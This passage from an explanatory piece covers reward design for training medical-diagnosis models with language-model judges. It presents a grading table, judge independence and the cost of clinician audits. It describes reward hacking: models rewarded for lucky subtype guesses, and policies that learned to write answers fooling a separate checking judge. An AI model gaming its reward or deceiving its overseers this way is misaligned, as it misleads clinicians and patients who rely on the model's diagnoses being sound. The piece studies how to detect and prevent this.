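| Right subtype, supported by a biopsy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| "Lymphoma" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.86 |
| Right subtype, but a guess | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Wrong subtype, also a guess | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.29 |

With these grades, a lucky guess gets a lower reward than the broader diagnosis and a well-supported subtype gets a higher one, which is close to what a doctor would want. But this depends heavily on the judge recognising a guess. If the judge gives the lucky guess full marks for support because the answer matches the reference, the reward rises to 1.00. *MedUPS* chose the weights in advance and didn't test others, so it isn't known how much the specificity and support criteria affect the trained models.

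The judge also needs the text of the case for this check, which makes each verdict more expensive. If clinicians shortened each reference diagnosis beforehand to what the case supports, the judge could penalise any further detail without reading the case. But the level of detail the case supports would change whenever the policy ordered another test.

Penalising only vagueness would be risky. In the lymphoma example, penalising the broader term would give the model even more reason to guess a subtype. Hua and colleagues also penalise diagnoses that contradict the case, which should catch some wrong guesses, but a guess that is merely unsupported could still pass.

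### Separate judges and clinician audits

Hua and colleagues used a different judge for the final test than for training, which takes little extra work because a test needs far fewer verdicts. But two language models can share a weakness. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used together as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent ones. In another study, policies trained with more capable judges learned to write answers that also fooled the separate judge meant to check them.

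A second judge is more useful if it comes from a different company and also applies a different rule. If the training judge accepts core matches, the test judge could classify each answer as exact, too broad, too specific or wrong in detail. This would reveal any shift between these groups during training, even if the number of accepted answers kept rising.

Clinicians provide a more independent check and could grade samples from several stages of training. *TrustMed-RL* saves a copy of its model every 20 updates, or 12 times in a run. If two physicians each graded 100 rewarded answers from every copy, at a minute per answer, the audit would take 40 hours of physician time. With samples of this size, they could detect a rise in false accepts from 5% to 20%, but could not reliably detect one from 5% to 8%. They would also need to grade some rejected answers to find false rejects.

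Having clinicians supply some of the rewards would take much more of their time. Egashira and colleagues alternated between a faulty verifier and an accurate one. When accuracy would otherwise have levelled off, using the accurate verifier at one step in ten was enough to prevent most of the lasting loss. When accuracy would otherwise have collapsed, they needed it at every second step. With *TrustMed-RL*'s 144 consultations per update and two physicians per answer, judging one update in ten would take about 125 hours of physicians' time over the whole run, and judging every second update would take more than 600.

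Audits are more practical, and the grades can also help improve the judge. As described earlier, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues brought a judge closer to physicians' grading with only 93 graded answers on one task. A team that finds too many false accepts could retrain the judge on the audited answers and resume training from an earlier copy of the policy. It would then need to audit the new judge, because the policy may learn to exploit different errors.
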